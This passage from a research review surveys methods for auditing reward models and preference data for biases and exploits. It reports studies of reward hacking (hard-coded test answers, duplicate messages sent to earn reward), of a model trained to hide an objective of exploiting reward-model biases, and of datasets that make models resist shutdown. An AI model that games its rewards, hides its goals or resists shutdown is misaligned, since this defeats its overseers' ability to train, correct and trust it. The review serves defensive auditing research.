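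| Overconfidence | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged | 22.6 points | −0.4 points |
| Position | Spread in accuracy as the correct option moves from A to D | 10.0 points | 6.3 points |
| Sycophancy | Agreement with a user's wrong answer when the model had the right one | 44% | 38% |
| Sycophancy | Agreement with a user's right answer when the model had the wrong one | 51% | 27% |

To test for length bias, Fein and colleagues had the models compare wrong solutions to school mathematics problems with correct ones that were either short or padded to nearly three times the length. The older model picked short correct solutions 49.5% of the time and padded ones 83.7% of the time, so its apparent skill on the padded ones came from their length. Removing the probe brought both figures to about 46%. The newer models had the opposite bias. The AllenAI model's accuracy dropped from 81.2%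 on short solutions to 56.2% on padded ones, perhaps because its developers had overcorrected for a preference for length. After the edit, its accuracy on padded solutions rose to 75.5%, with no loss on short ones.

The overconfidence test put a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" before an answer. The phrase should lower a reward model's score for a right answer and raise it for a wrong one. Before the edit, the Llama-based Skywork model scored the version without the phrase higher in about 99% of cases on the knowledge test MMLU, whether or not it had identified the right answer. After the edit, it scored that version higher 65% of the time when it had identified the right answer and 34% of the time when it hadn't. The edit therefore revealed a useful signal of correctness that the model's general bias against hedging had hidden.

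Most of the improvement for position comes from the older model. Across the four newer models, the spread fell only from 7.0 to 6.3 points.

The probe did not work well on sycophancy. Removing the direction for agreement reduced agreement with wrong answers by 6 points, but agreement with right answers by 24. A linear classifier could separate long answers from short ones almost perfectly in the newer models' activations, but it separated justified from unjustified agreement only weakly, with AUCs between 0.49 and 0.77. The reward models seem to represent agreement in much the same way whether the user is right or wrong, so removing a single direction can't remove one kind and keep the other.

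The fifth bias is toward the style of particular language models. Fein and colleagues measured how much more likely each response was under one language model than under a panel of others, and correlated this with the response's reward. The correlations averaged only about 0.1, but individual ones reached 0.37, and all five reward models tended to give higher rewards to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. These correlations could partly reflect quality, because a good language model may assign higher probability to good answers.

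The paper claims that a probe can't fix this bias, but it supports the claim with an argument rather than an edit like those in the table. Its classifier results are some evidence against the claim, since removing one direction brought style detection close to chance in four of the five models.

The edits did little damage elsewhere. Removing all the probe directions together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3%. When each reward model picked the best of 64 solutions to a math problem, removing the length direction raised average accuracy only from 62.1% to 62.8%, and nearly all of the gain came from the older model. A length probe can therefore correct a measurable bias without much changing which answers a good reward model selects.

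### From an exploit back to the pairs

An auditor who has found an exploit in a reward model may want to know which pairs taught it. For the head alone there is an exact answer. Suppose that the features stay fixed while the head trains, with the usual penalty (λ/2)·|w|² on large weights. At the minimum, the weight on feature i is

wᵢ = (1/λ) · average over pairs of [σ(r(rejected) − r(chosen)) · (fᵢ(chosen) − fᵢ(rejected))].

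Each pair's share of the formatting weight is therefore proportional to its difference in formatting multiplied by the factor that sets the strength of its update. For example, if a pair's chosen response has two more units of formatting than the rejected one, and the model already scores it two points higher, the pair's share is proportional to 0.12 × 2 = 0.24. If the chosen response in a second pair has only one more unit of formatting, but the model scores it two points lower than the rejected one, that pair's share is proportional to 0.88 × 1 = 0.88. The second pair accounts for more of the weight, although a search for the largest difference in formatting would rank the first pair higher.

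Training also changes the layers that compute the features, which the formula doesn't account for. An influence function includes those layers, but only approximately. An auditor could combine the two by using the feature's contribution to the score as the influence function's target, much as Kowal and colleagues used the strength of a concept. None of the reward-model studies above has done this for a named exploit and then retrained without the pairs it found.

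Some exploits may not come from bad pairs. The sycophancy that Fein and colleagues observed is a likely example, since it could come from the correctly labelled pairs that Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe, in which the user is right.

### What the base model brings

Reward models start from pretrained language models, and some of their preferences predate any training on preference pairs. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading reward models built on either Llama or Gemma. They had each model score possible one-word answers to questions such as what, in one word, is the greatest thing ever. They then compared the scores for two groups of words from psychology: agency words, about individual achievement (such as "success" and "freedom"), and communion words, about relationships (such as "love" and "friends").

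Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The difference was medium-sized, about 0.4 standard deviations. On average, the ten highest-scoring words included five communion words and no agency words for the Gemma-based models, compared with 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for the Llama-based models. In earlier work from 2025, Christian and colleagues compared two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data. The Gemma-based model scored versions of "Love" highest, while the Llama-based model scored versions of "Freedom" highest.

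The difference was already present in the language models that the reward models were built on. On the same questions, the pretrained Llama model gave relatively more probability to agency words and the pretrained Gemma model to communion words. Christian and colleagues treated the log of the ratio between two models' probabilities as a reward, as IR³ does, but they compared Llama with Gemma rather than a policy with its own checkpoint. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models, and the gap generally grew with model size.

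Finally, they trained reward models on both bases with identical data and settings, and repeated this with different sources and amounts of preference data. The difference appeared again and persisted. This is strong evidence that the base model matters, because both bases were trained on the same preference pairs. However, scores for single words are very different from scores for full answers, and a preference for "Freedom" over "Love" is a value rather than an exploit.

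The Skywork models in Fein and colleagues' study suggest that the base model affects exploits too. All three went through the same training pipeline, but the one built on the smaller Qwen model agreed with users' wrong answers 43% of the time, compared with 24% for the larger Qwen model and 31% for the Llama one. The training pairs alone can't explain that gap, though model size may matter as much as pretraining. All three penalised padding and hedging, which suggests that the cause is the shared data or training method, or something most language models have in common.

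Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models strongly preferred jargon, although the labels favored it only slightly. Inheritance from the base model might also help explain this result. If the base model already associates technical language with good answers, a slight bias in the preference pairs would be enough to produce a strong preference, though nobody has tested this.

An auditor could test this directly by training reward models on two datasets and two base models, in all four combinations. An exploit that appears with only one dataset, but on both base models, probably comes from the preference pairs, so ranking them is worthwhile. If it appears with only one base model, but on both datasets, the auditor could remove every suspect pair and still find the exploit after retraining. The developer would then have to choose another base model, add pairs that reward the opposite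 behaviour, or edit the reward model itself.

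## Correcting the data and retraining to test the diagnosis

If retraining on corrected data weakens a behaviour more than retraining after a similar change to random pairs, the corrected pairs had contributed to that behaviour, at least for that model and training recipe. Correctly labelled pairs can also teach an unwanted habit, so the result doesn't show that the original labels were wrong.

A failed correction is harder to interpret, because other pairs may still teach the behaviour even if the diagnosis was right. Adding the suspect examples to data that doesn't produce the behaviour can help test the diagnosis. Rosser and Lee tried this with refusals in the supervised fine-tuning data for OLMo 3. Training on the coding problems alone had not made the model refuse more. When they added the examples that a probe or an LLM judge had ranked in the top quarter for refusal, the refusals returned,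 so those examples were enough to teach refusal to a model otherwise fine-tuned only on code.

### Filtering or flipping

Filtering out a pair removes its gradient from training, while flipping its label reverses the gradient's direction. The gradient has a weight of σ(−m), where m is the margin by which the model scores the chosen response above the rejected one, and a flip changes the sign of m. If m is 2, the pair has a weight of 0.12 as labelled and 0.88 in the opposite direction once flipped.

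The table assumes that the model ranks the two responses correctly by two points, whatever the label.

| Label | Pair kept | Pair filtered | Pair flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.12 towards the better response | 0 | 0.88 towards the worse response |
| Wrong | 0.88 towards the worse response | 0 | 0.12 towards the better response |

Filtering achieves most of the benefit of flipping when a label is wrong, and does far less damage when the label is right. If a share p of the flagged labels are wrong, the average pull towards the better response is 0.12 − p with the pairs kept, zero with them filtered and p − 0.88 with them flipped. Filtering beats keeping the pairs once more than 12% of the labels are wrong, but flipping beats filtering only above 88%. At the start of DPO, every margin is zero and both thresholds are 50%. In Min and colleagues' review of HH-RLHF, 55% of the most suspect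 length pairs were mislabelled, excluding ties, so filtering would be the safer choice for most of training.

These weights describe how strongly training pushes the model, not the outcome. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) reports that DPO on HH-RLHF rarely reversed the model's ranking of a pair before overfitting began, and mostly widened margins that were already correct. A flipped pair may therefore shift the model without making it prefer the newly chosen response.

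Wrong labels still make the trained model worse. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) compared a small Qwen model trained with plain DPO on partly flipped UltraFeedback labels against the same model trained on the original labels. The model trained on flipped labels won 45.9% of comparisons at the lowest share of flips and 34.5% at the highest. An auditor who flips correct labels by mistake adds the same kind of error.

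Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared removing flagged preference pairs with flipping their labels. They used five methods to flag pairs, including a vote of six public reward models, and applied each method to four datasets, including HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback. They then trained Llama-3-8B with the flagged pairs either removed or flipped, and scored its answers with a reward model not used for flagging. Removal gave a higher average score than flipping in 16 of the 20 comparisons. Flipping did worse than training on the unmodified data in 17 of the 20, and removal did worse in seven.

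Yeh and Li read 50 of the flagged pairs from HelpSteer2 and found that many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions with no information about the products. Flipping the label can't fix such a pair, because it just rewards a different weak answer. However, the experiment may exaggerate the harm from flipping in DPO, because Yeh and Li first fine-tuned each model on the chosen responses. A flip therefore changed which response the model learned to copy as well as which one it learned to prefer.

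Flipping preference labels looks better than filtering for changing one behaviour. It reduced harmful answers more than filtering did in Goodfire's OLMo 2 experiment, and it restored much of the safety accuracy of a reward model trained on LMArena votes. In both cases, most of the flipped pairs contained a refusal and a compliant answer, so flipping them trained the model to refuse, while filtering them out could only stop it from being trained to comply.

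A training method can also assess labels pair by pair. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) uses the model's current margin to estimate whether a label is right, reversed or close to a tie, and adjusts the pair's effect on training accordingly. Across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, the method won 60.5% of comparisons with plain DPO on average, against 55.5% for the next-best method. However, a model that has already learned a bias may treat labels that contradict it as errors. Cho and colleagues report that the method was stable when they checked for this kind of self-confirmation. Those checks don't settle what would happen with an artifact that runs through most of a dataset, since the model would learn it early.

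### Controls for a retraining test

The basic control is to remove the same number of examples at random. In Rosser and Lee's test with planted financial advice, filtering with influence functions left 12.2% of answers misaligned, but removing a random half of the data did almost as well, at 13.9%. They also removed data in steps to reduce answers that present both sides of an issue. These answers became less common as they removed more data, but random removal reduced them just as much.

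Retrained models should also be tested on general benchmarks, because damage to a model can look like a successful correction. One of Rosser and Lee's probes seemed to work well at reducing answers that bring in ethical frameworks. But the retrained model had barely learned to act as an assistant, and on every other behaviour it scored like the model before fine-tuning. Safety tests also need to include harmless requests, because a model can avoid giving harmful answers by refusing everything.

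The measure of success should also be independent of the method that picked the data. If the same probe is used for both, the retrained model may score well by avoiding whatever the probe detects, including things unrelated to the behaviour. Using a separate evaluator may not be enough. Yeh and Li's best method selected pairs by a vote of reward models, and another reward model scored the results. Reward models share some biases, such as favouring text typical of one Qwen model, so part of the gain could reflect those biases. Yeh and Li also added comparisons by GPT-4o, which agreed well with people on a sample of 50. But their 13 cleaning methods do not include random removal, so it is unclear how much of any gain came from choosing the right pairs.

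Chance differences between training runs can also look like an effect of correcting the data. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for data attribution, includes a test that removes only 30 flagged examples, retrains the model, and averages the results over five rounds of generating answers. Averaging reduces the noise from sampling, but only repeated training would show how much the results vary between training runs.

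### Four ways to correct for a concept

Bhalla and colleagues compared four corrections meant to stop a model from learning an unwanted concept that happens to correlate with the labels. The simplest is filtering, which can remove whole pairs or only some tokens. Token filtering keeps the pair but excludes from the loss any tokens that express the concept, such as the asterisks that mark bold text.

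Reward shaping subtracts a concept score from the reward:

r′ = r − λs,

where s measures how strongly a response expresses the concept and λ sets the strength of the correction. The score can come from a probe or a sparse autoencoder feature. DPO has no separate reward, so the correction goes inside the loss:

−log σ(βΔ + λ[s(chosen) − s(rejected)]),

where Δ is the chosen response's log-likelihood ratio minus the rejected one's. Suppose the concept is bold text, and the second term is 2 for a pair whose chosen response has more of it. At the start of training Δ is zero, so the pair's weight falls from 0.5 to σ(−2), or 0.12. For a pair whose rejected response has more bold text, the term is −2 and the weight rises to 0.88. The model therefore learns less from pairs that the concept can explain and more from pairs that go against it. Unlike flipping, shaping never pulls against a label, since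 the weight can approach zero but can't change sign. A negative λ strengthens the concept instead.

Activation steering adds the concept's direction to the model's activations during training. This makes responses that express the concept more likely without changing the weights, so training does less to build the concept into the weights. The developer stops adding the direction after training. The fourth correction, inoculation prompting, works the same way but uses an instruction in the training prompts that asks for the unwanted trait, such as telling the model to use emoji liberally. The developer removes the instruction after training.

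Bhalla and colleagues first tried the corrections on traits they had planted in Dolci, such as a habit of mentioning goblins. All four corrections generally reduced the traits greatly. Token filtering was less reliable for diffuse traits such as formality, which have no particular tokens to remove.

### Bold text, emoji and tables

DPO on the original Dolci data makes a model format its answers more heavily. Bhalla and colleagues tried to prevent this in Llama-3.1-8B by targeting one of five habits at a time: bold text, emoji, tables, horizontal rules or em dashes. They counted each habit with a text search, so the measure doesn't depend on a judge's taste. They report the result as recovery:

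(rate after plain DPO − rate after correction) / (rate after plain DPO − rate at the SFT checkpoint).

If a habit appears in 10% of the checkpoint's answers, 50% after plain DPO and 20% after a correction, the recovery is 75%.

Token filtering and reward shaping came closest to restoring the checkpoint's rates, with little loss on reasoning tests. The results varied a great deal with the tool used to detect the habit. On a scale where 1 means no misses and no false alarms, the difference between average activations scored 0.52 at detecting bold tokens, a linear probe 0.67, and a probe that also takes the preceding tokens into account 0.93.

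Corrections aimed at one habit usually reduced the others too. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that their linear probes were detecting heavy formatting in general. For example, suppose the labels reward bold text and tables equally, so that r = bold + table, and a probe meant for bold text also responds to tables, with s = 0.8·bold + 0.6·table. Subtracting s with λ = 1 leaves r′ = 0.2·bold + 0.4·table, which cuts the reward for tables by 60% even though the correction was aimed only at bold text.

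Sparse autoencoder features caused less spillover but removed less of the targeted habit. They may be too narrow, with one feature for bold text in markdown and another for bold text in LaTeX, so that correcting for one leaves the other in place. The better tool depends on the goal, since a developer who wants plainer answers overall may welcome the spillover, while one who wants to drop emoji but keep tables will not.

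### Restoring refusals

The safety experiments are the best test of a diagnosis on original labels. To correct for pairs that reward compliance with unsafe requests, Bhalla and colleagues gave every response a refusal score, based on the difference between each checkpoint's activations on harmful and harmless prompts. Filtering removed the 5% of pairs in which the rejected response's refusal score most exceeded the chosen one's, or about 13,000 pairs in Dolci. Reward shaping used the same scores with a negative λ to strengthen refusal.

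Each cell in the table shows the rate of harmful responses, followed by the share of harmless requests that the model answered.

| Model | SFT checkpoint | Plain DPO | Filtering | Steering | Reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7% / 88.8% | 21.7% / 98.8% | 15.6% / 96.0% | 5.9% / 82.0% | 4.0% / 84.4% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 12.0% / 89.6% | 13.2% / 98.0% | 5.8% / 93.2% | 9.4% / 91.6% | 1.4% / 80.4% |
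| OLMo 3.1 32B | 9.0% / 90.0% | 14.3% / 100% | 5.1% / 97.6% | 11.6% / 99.6% | 3.4% / 96.4% |
| Tulu 3 70B | 7.4% / 88.4% | 19.7% / 97.6% | 5.0% / 94.0% | 17.9% / 98.4% | 0.3% / 85.6% |

Filtering out 5% of the pairs eliminated the increase in harmful responses on every model. There was no comparison run with a random 5% removed, but random removal is very unlikely to cut harmful responses from 19.7% to 5.0%. The drop is strong evidence that pairs favouring compliance over refusal caused the loss of safety, including in the Tulu model, which was trained on a different dataset.

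Reward shaping reduced harmful responses the most on all four models, and Bhalla and colleagues consider it the most consistent method. Its advantage is less clear because on three of the models it also reduced answers to harmless requests below the SFT checkpoint's level, more than reversing one of DPO's improvements. Filtering improved every model over its SFT checkpoint on both measures. A smaller λ might give shaping a similar balance, since λ controls the tradeoff between safety and refusing too much. The results for the two smallest models are the best of several settings, so they may overstate how well every method works.

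Filtering and shaping both kept reasoning accuracy within about a point of plain DPO. Goodfire describes the result as improving both safety and performance. That is true compared with the SFT checkpoint, but the performance gain comes from DPO, not the correction.

Steering did worse, especially on the larger models. Bhalla and colleagues had steered the model during training as it processed the chosen responses. After training, adding the refusal direction changed the model's behaviour less than it had before, which suggests that the model had partly learned to counteract the steering. Steering on the rejected responses instead lowered the 70-billion-parameter model's harmful responses to 8.8%. The researchers left inoculation prompting out of these results because it gave no consistent improvement. It had worked on the planted traits, so success with planted flaws may not carry over to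 other flaws.

### Four narrow habits

The corrections were much less effective against the four narrow habits that Bhalla and colleagues found through Dolci's prompts. The table shows the lowest value that any correction reached and how much of DPO's increase that correction undid.

| Habit | SFT checkpoint | Plain DPO | Best correction | Increase undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented links (number) | 37 | 412 | 354, text filter | 15% |
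| Praise for physics questions (1 to 7) | 1.32 | 2.18 | 1.80, reward shaping | 44% |
| Recognising benchmarks | 8% | 25% | 23%, reward shaping | 12% |
| Fan fiction about fish and flatulence (1 to 7) | 3.26 | 3.87 | 3.83, text filter | 7% |

Only the fall in invented links was statistically reliable. It followed the removal of 9,732 pairs, or 3.75% of Dolci, in which a simple text search found a web address in the chosen response. Reward shaping based on activations left the number of invented links between 399 and 429. Even after the text filter, the model invented nearly ten times as many links as the SFT checkpoint.

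The result for physics is promising, though not statistically significant. Praise never rose as the researchers increased the strength of the correction, and it fell most at the strongest setting, as it would if the effect were real. With only 100 test prompts, a modest effect could easily fail to reach significance.

### Why a correct diagnosis may not be enough

One reason is that concepts overlap. The formula r′ = r − λs treats the reward as a sum of separate parts, but praise for physics questions combines a topic with a tone. If chosen responses elsewhere in Dolci are also warm or encouraging, the model can learn that tone from them and use it when answering physics questions. Subtracting all warmth from the reward would probably work better, but it would also remove warmth that users want.

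The data may also contain too few examples of the concept for the correction to work. Shaping depends on the difference in s between the two responses, so it does little if that difference is close to zero for almost every pair. Raising λ then mostly magnifies noise in the scores. This may have happened when Bhalla and colleagues, who had found few clearly sycophantic pairs outside physics, tried to reduce sycophancy in general. A stronger correction reduced sycophancy only to about the level of the SFT checkpoint, and very strong ones lowered reasoning accuracy without reducing sycophancy further.

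To check this explanation, they tried traits with a clearer presence in the data. Reward shaping made the model steadily more playful as they raised the strength, but average reasoning accuracy fell by 10.7 points at the highest strength. They also strengthened a poetic tone using only about 6,400 creative-writing pairs, or 2.4% of Dolci. That model did better on a creative-writing benchmark and no worse at reasoning. These results show that shaping can work even on a small part of a dataset. The results are weaker evidence that sparse data explains the failures, because both experiments amplified a trait, which may be easier than removing one.

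A third possibility is that the model already had the behaviour before preference training. The supervised fine-tuning (SFT) checkpoint scored high on the sycophancy tests, so undoing everything DPO added would still leave a sycophantic model. Similarly, the SFT data contains a much larger group of fan fiction stories than the preference data, and anything in the preference pairs that encourages fan fiction may bring out a habit the model already had. To plant their traits, Bhalla and colleagues had to rewrite about 5% of the SFT answers as well, because it is hard to teach a trait with DPO when the checkpoint almost never shows it.

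The same problem can affect supervised fine-tuning. Rosser and Lee deleted every bold marker from their training examples, yet the retrained model used bold text in as many answers as before. They suspected that OLMo 3 had learned such behaviours in mid-training, an earlier stage that includes instructions and worked reasoning. In support of this, they found that even before any fine-tuning, starting the model's reasoning with "Okay" was enough to produce some of the behaviours at their usual rate. Filtering worked somewhat better when they repeated it on a version of OLMo 3 from before mid-training, most clearly for telling users that their feelings are valid. An auditor can quickly check for this problem by measuring the behaviour at each available checkpoint before editing any data. If the behaviour is already common at the SFT checkpoint, the examples to look for are in an earlier dataset.

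## Whether internals find more than reading the text

Instead of using gradients or activations, an auditor can have a language model read the preference pairs. When researchers knew which flaw they were looking for, neither approach was always better. Influence scores caught more planted label flips than GPT-4o did, but an LLM judge did better than Goodfire's probe when the researchers removed only a few pairs. Finding a flaw that nobody has named is a different task, and a good enough reader might manage it from the text alone.

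### Asking a language model for the rules

In constitutional AI, a training method, a language model labels responses by following a written list of principles, called a constitution. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, run this process backwards. Their method, ICAI, starts from existing labels and looks for a list c of at most n principles that maximises

agreement(original labels, labels from a language model that follows c).

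The method gives a language model one pair at a time, with its label, to generate principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". It uses an embedding model to group near-duplicates and keeps one principle from each group. The language model then classifies each remaining principle, for each pair, as favouring the first response, favouring the second or not relevant. The method ranks the principles by the number of labels they match minus the number they contradict, and the final list contains the highest-ranked ones. By default, it leaves out any principle relevant to fewer than 10% of the pairs.

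Findeis and colleagues tried this on 30 artificial pairs that followed three arbitrary rules, including a preference for lemon over raspberry ice cream. The principles often came close to the real rules. In a harder test, they reversed human labels from AlpacaEval, so that each label went against the majority. GPT-4o derived principles from 65 reversed pairs and used them to label 65 new pairs, matching 66% of the reversed labels. Without the principles, it matched 27%, so always picking the response GPT-4o liked less would have matched 73%. On the original labels, the principles made almost no difference because GPT-4o already agreed with most of those labels, so high agreement there is weak evidence that the principles describe the annotators' reasons.

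Movva and colleagues compared ICAI with WIMHF, their method based on sparse features. WIMHF found more than 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences as ICAI. It also found that LMArena users tend to vote for unsafe content over refusals, which ICAI missed. ICAI's 10% cut-off might explain part of the gap, since the feature for avoiding sexual content occurs in only 9% of LMArena's pairs, but it can't explain all of it, because the refusal feature occurs in 16%. ICAI also proposes principles from one pair at a time, whereas WIMHF's autoencoder learns from differences that recur across the dataset.

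However, reading the text can also reveal the LMArena problem. Movva and colleagues note that another method, which prompts language models and clusters their outputs, also found that many LMArena labels conflict with safety. WIMHF is also close to a text-only audit, because its features come from a separate embedding model. But its autoencoder gives about 20 features with reliable descriptions, compared with about 13 from using the 32 embedding dimensions that vary most.

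### Testing explanations by editing responses

A plausible explanation of a preference may still be wrong. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests explanations of a reward model's scores by editing the responses. A language model compares two scored responses and proposes a behaviour that might explain the gap, such as friendlier framing. Another model adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. If the explanation is right, the first edit should raise the score and the second should lower it.

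He and colleagues also use the outcomes as training data. They fine-tune a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on GPT-4o's explanations, then train it with DPO to prefer explanations that pass both edits over ones that don't. The table shows how often explanations passed both edits on 300 new pairs. The older method chooses from a fixed list of attributes.

| Reward model | Older method | GPT-4o | Small model before DPO | Small model after DPO |
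|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 21% | 36% | 32% | 48% |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 23% | 35% | 27% | 41% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 19% | 38% | 38% | 43% |

DPO helps on all three reward models, but more than half of the explanations still fail. Some failures may come from clumsy edits. Even so, the results are a reason to be careful with any explanation a language model writes, including descriptions of sparse features. Movva and colleagues check their descriptions against feature values but don't edit responses to see whether annotators' choices change.

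From 50 pairs that RM-Mistral-7B had scored, He and colleagues identified six possible exploits: padding, polished wording, repeating the user's own details, widening the topic, sounding decisive and stating precise confidence levels. Few auditors would think to test the last one, since stating one's confidence usually looks like good practice. The search was not completely open, because the small model's training data included two collections meant to cover known reward-model exploits, one of them from Bharadwaj and colleagues.

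To correct the reward model, He and colleagues added the exploits to rejected responses and trained the model to keep preferring the chosen ones. They also trained a control on the same amount of ordinary preference data. On RewardHackBench, RM-Mistral-7B's accuracy rose from 70.2% to 78.7%, but the control reached 76.2%, so most of that gain didn't depend on the exploits. Training on the exploits mattered more on JudgeBiasBench, where accuracy rose from 69.0% to 74.5% and the control reached only 70.1%.

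RewardExplainer doesn't need activations, and its edits give more direct evidence of what changes a score than a correlation with a feature does. However, it doesn't identify the training pairs that led to the exploit.

### When a feature marks something simpler

Audits that use internals need a comparison with plain text. Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, show what can go wrong without one. They took 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward pieces of reasoning from a public collection of reinforcement-learning outputs. They trained a sparse autoencoder on Llama-3.1-8B's activations for these texts and looked for features that separated the two groups.

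A selected subset of the 16,384 features separated the two groups of texts cleanly, with a silhouette score of 0.79 on a scale from −1 to 1, where a high score means that each text lies closer to its own group than to the other. This does not establish that the features mark good reasoning, because a simple classifier that uses only the frequencies of words and short phrases also separated the groups, with an AUC of 0.83 in cross-validation and 0.75 on held-out texts.

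Much of the difference between the two groups was whether the model had finished its answer. A boxed final answer appeared in 99% of the high-reward texts and 69% of the low-reward ones. Length alone gave an AUC of 0.60. Adding the boxed answer and a properly closed reasoning section raised it to 0.70, though that figure is imprecise, with a reported spread of 0.20 either way. Completeness probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The word-based classifier still reached 0.83 after the researchers removed digits and answer phrases, so the groups must differ in other vocabulary, perhaps because they contain different problems.

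The separation looked stronger than it was because the researchers chose features that distinguished the groups and then measured the separation on the same texts. Across all the features, the silhouette score was only 0.005. If all 16,384 features were noise, about 820 would still differ between the groups at the usual 5% significance level. Nagilla and colleagues point out this problem themselves. They also tried a general-purpose autoencoder for the same model, trained on ordinary text, and none of its features met their selection threshold.

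Any audit that picks features because they predict a label runs the same risks. For preference data, an auditor should select features on one part of the dataset, test them on another, and report how much they add to a simple text classifier trained on the same pairs. If the classifier does just as well without the features, the pattern may still be a real artifact that a reward model would learn, but the auditor could have found it without a sparse autoencoder.

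### Blind searches for planted behaviour

Blind tests compare tools more fairly because the auditor doesn't know what to look for. The best-known one comes from Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). According to *Diff Mining* (2026), researchers gave a model 52 false beliefs about what reward models favour, such as recipes that contain chocolate, and then trained it to hide these beliefs. The model's hidden objective was to exploit the supposed biases.

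*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams discovered the objective. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that inspecting sparse autoencoder features helped, but this was one of several techniques, so the success rate doesn't show whether the teams needed the features. *Diff Mining* also found traces of the false beliefs by comparing a model's output scores for possible next words before and after training. The words that stood out included "Kotlin" and "chocolate", which both appear in the planted beliefs.

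Human teams can't repeat a game once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI investigator. They prepared 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as deferring to users who are wrong. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, chatted with a model, with or without one extra tool, and then made ten guesses about the planted behaviour. With chat alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which doesn't use internals, raised this to 58.0%. It has a second language model write many different openings, which the model under investigation continues as plain text outside the chat format.

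Tools that use internals helped only on some models. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest targets, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received weaker training in secrecy. They lowered the rate by three to four points on models with stronger training in secrecy. Sparse autoencoders rarely helped. In one of their better cases, they raised the number of runs that detected a bias against AI regulation from 1 to 8 out of 16, but two text-only tools reached 15.

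Part of the difficulty was that the investigator made poor use of what the tools found. For example, one model cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the answers to test cases. The autoencoder found features about competitive programming, but the investigator kept asking generic coding questions. A stronger investigator might do better with the same evidence. The investigator also had no access to the training data, so these results apply more to auditing a finished model than to auditing preference pairs.

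How researchers plant a behaviour also affects how easily an auditor can find it. Szablewski and colleagues used several methods to train small OLMo 2 and Gemma models to have harmless quirks, such as favouring Italian food, and adjusted the training so that each quirk appeared about equally often under every method. Activation-based tools were often worse at finding quirks built into OLMo 2's own preference data than quirks added in a separate round of training afterwards. Sparse autoencoders gave little usable signal.

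Of these tests, mixing a quirk into ordinary preference data comes closest to a natural flaw, so results on separately planted quirks probably overstate how well internals work. Even in that test, activation-based tools recovered some of the quirks, while a language model that read the trained models' answers to unrelated prompts found almost nothing in most cases.

### Reading a dataset to predict its effects

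Ideally, an auditor could predict what training data will do to a model before anyone trains on it. To test this ability, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, searched for small fine-tuning datasets that look ordinary but change a model's behaviour in a way readers don't expect. They found 6,575 across eight behaviours. One contains everyday questions and answers, but a model trained on it apologises repeatedly when criticised. The datasets contain example answers rather than preference pairs.

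They then asked machine-learning researchers and a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read 64 of the datasets and pick the resulting behaviour from a list of eight. Many datasets caused more than one of the behaviours, so the table gives two scores.

| Auditor | Picked any behaviour the dataset caused | Picked the intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50% | 12.5% |
| 21 researchers | 63% | 21% |
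| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% | 57% |

The first score overstates how well everyone can predict effects from the text. About 67% of these datasets made the trained model more likely to resist being shut down, so an auditor who gave that answer every time would have beaten the researchers without reading anything. GPT-5.6 Sol often gave that answer when it missed the intended behaviour. The second score is better evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol can predict effects from the text, and its lead over the researchers is larger on that score.

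Even so, language models miss many effects. For 20% of the datasets in the full collection, none of the three GPT-5.6 models picked the intended behaviour. Ordinary data should be easier, because Ye and colleagues' search favoured datasets whose effects language models failed to predict. Larger models were not reliably better, so progress in general ability may not solve the problem. The study doesn't include an auditor that uses gradients or activations. Adding one would help test whether internals reveal effects that readers miss.

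### What features and summaries each notice

Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, compared sparse features with language-model summaries on the same record of a large model learning to play the strategy game Diplomacy, at about 50,000 tokens per game. For the summaries, one language model condensed each game and then each batch of games, and another proposed ways play had changed. For the features, they ran a separate Gemma model over the text, found the features that rose or fell during training, and had a language model group related ones.

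The two methods found different things. The summaries showed changes in strategy, such as growing hostility to Germany, and a drop in mistakes with the game's tools. The features revealed local habits that the summaries mostly missed, including ultimatums, mid-thought corrections and a tendency to adopt a Napoleonic persona with royal titles.

To test the findings, Yan and colleagues showed language models two 250-token excerpts and asked which came later in training, first without and then with a finding as a hint. The hint significantly improved accuracy for 26 of 29 findings from grouped features and 9 of 20 from single features, but only 3 of 14 from summaries. The test favours findings about local habits, because a strategy that develops over a whole game is hard to see in such short excerpts. Three experts who read the findings without excerpts rated the summaries slightly more helpful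 than the grouped features.

People also found it hard to tell which findings would be useful. When 32 volunteers tried the excerpt task, a hint about dividing the map into spheres of influence raised their accuracy by 52 points, while one about switching to foreign languages lowered it by 28. Some excerpts for the foreign-language hint contained no foreign language.

The features also exposed a reward exploit. The model earned 0.02 points for each message it sent during certain phases, and it learned to send duplicates. It also started to write duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing. A text search confirmed both. Duplicates can be counted without a sparse autoencoder, but someone has to think of counting them, and here the idea came from the features. Another feature distinguished a successful training run from a failed one three steps before their rewards diverged. It marked correct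 use of the tool that ends a phase of the game, so counting tool calls would probably have given the same warning.

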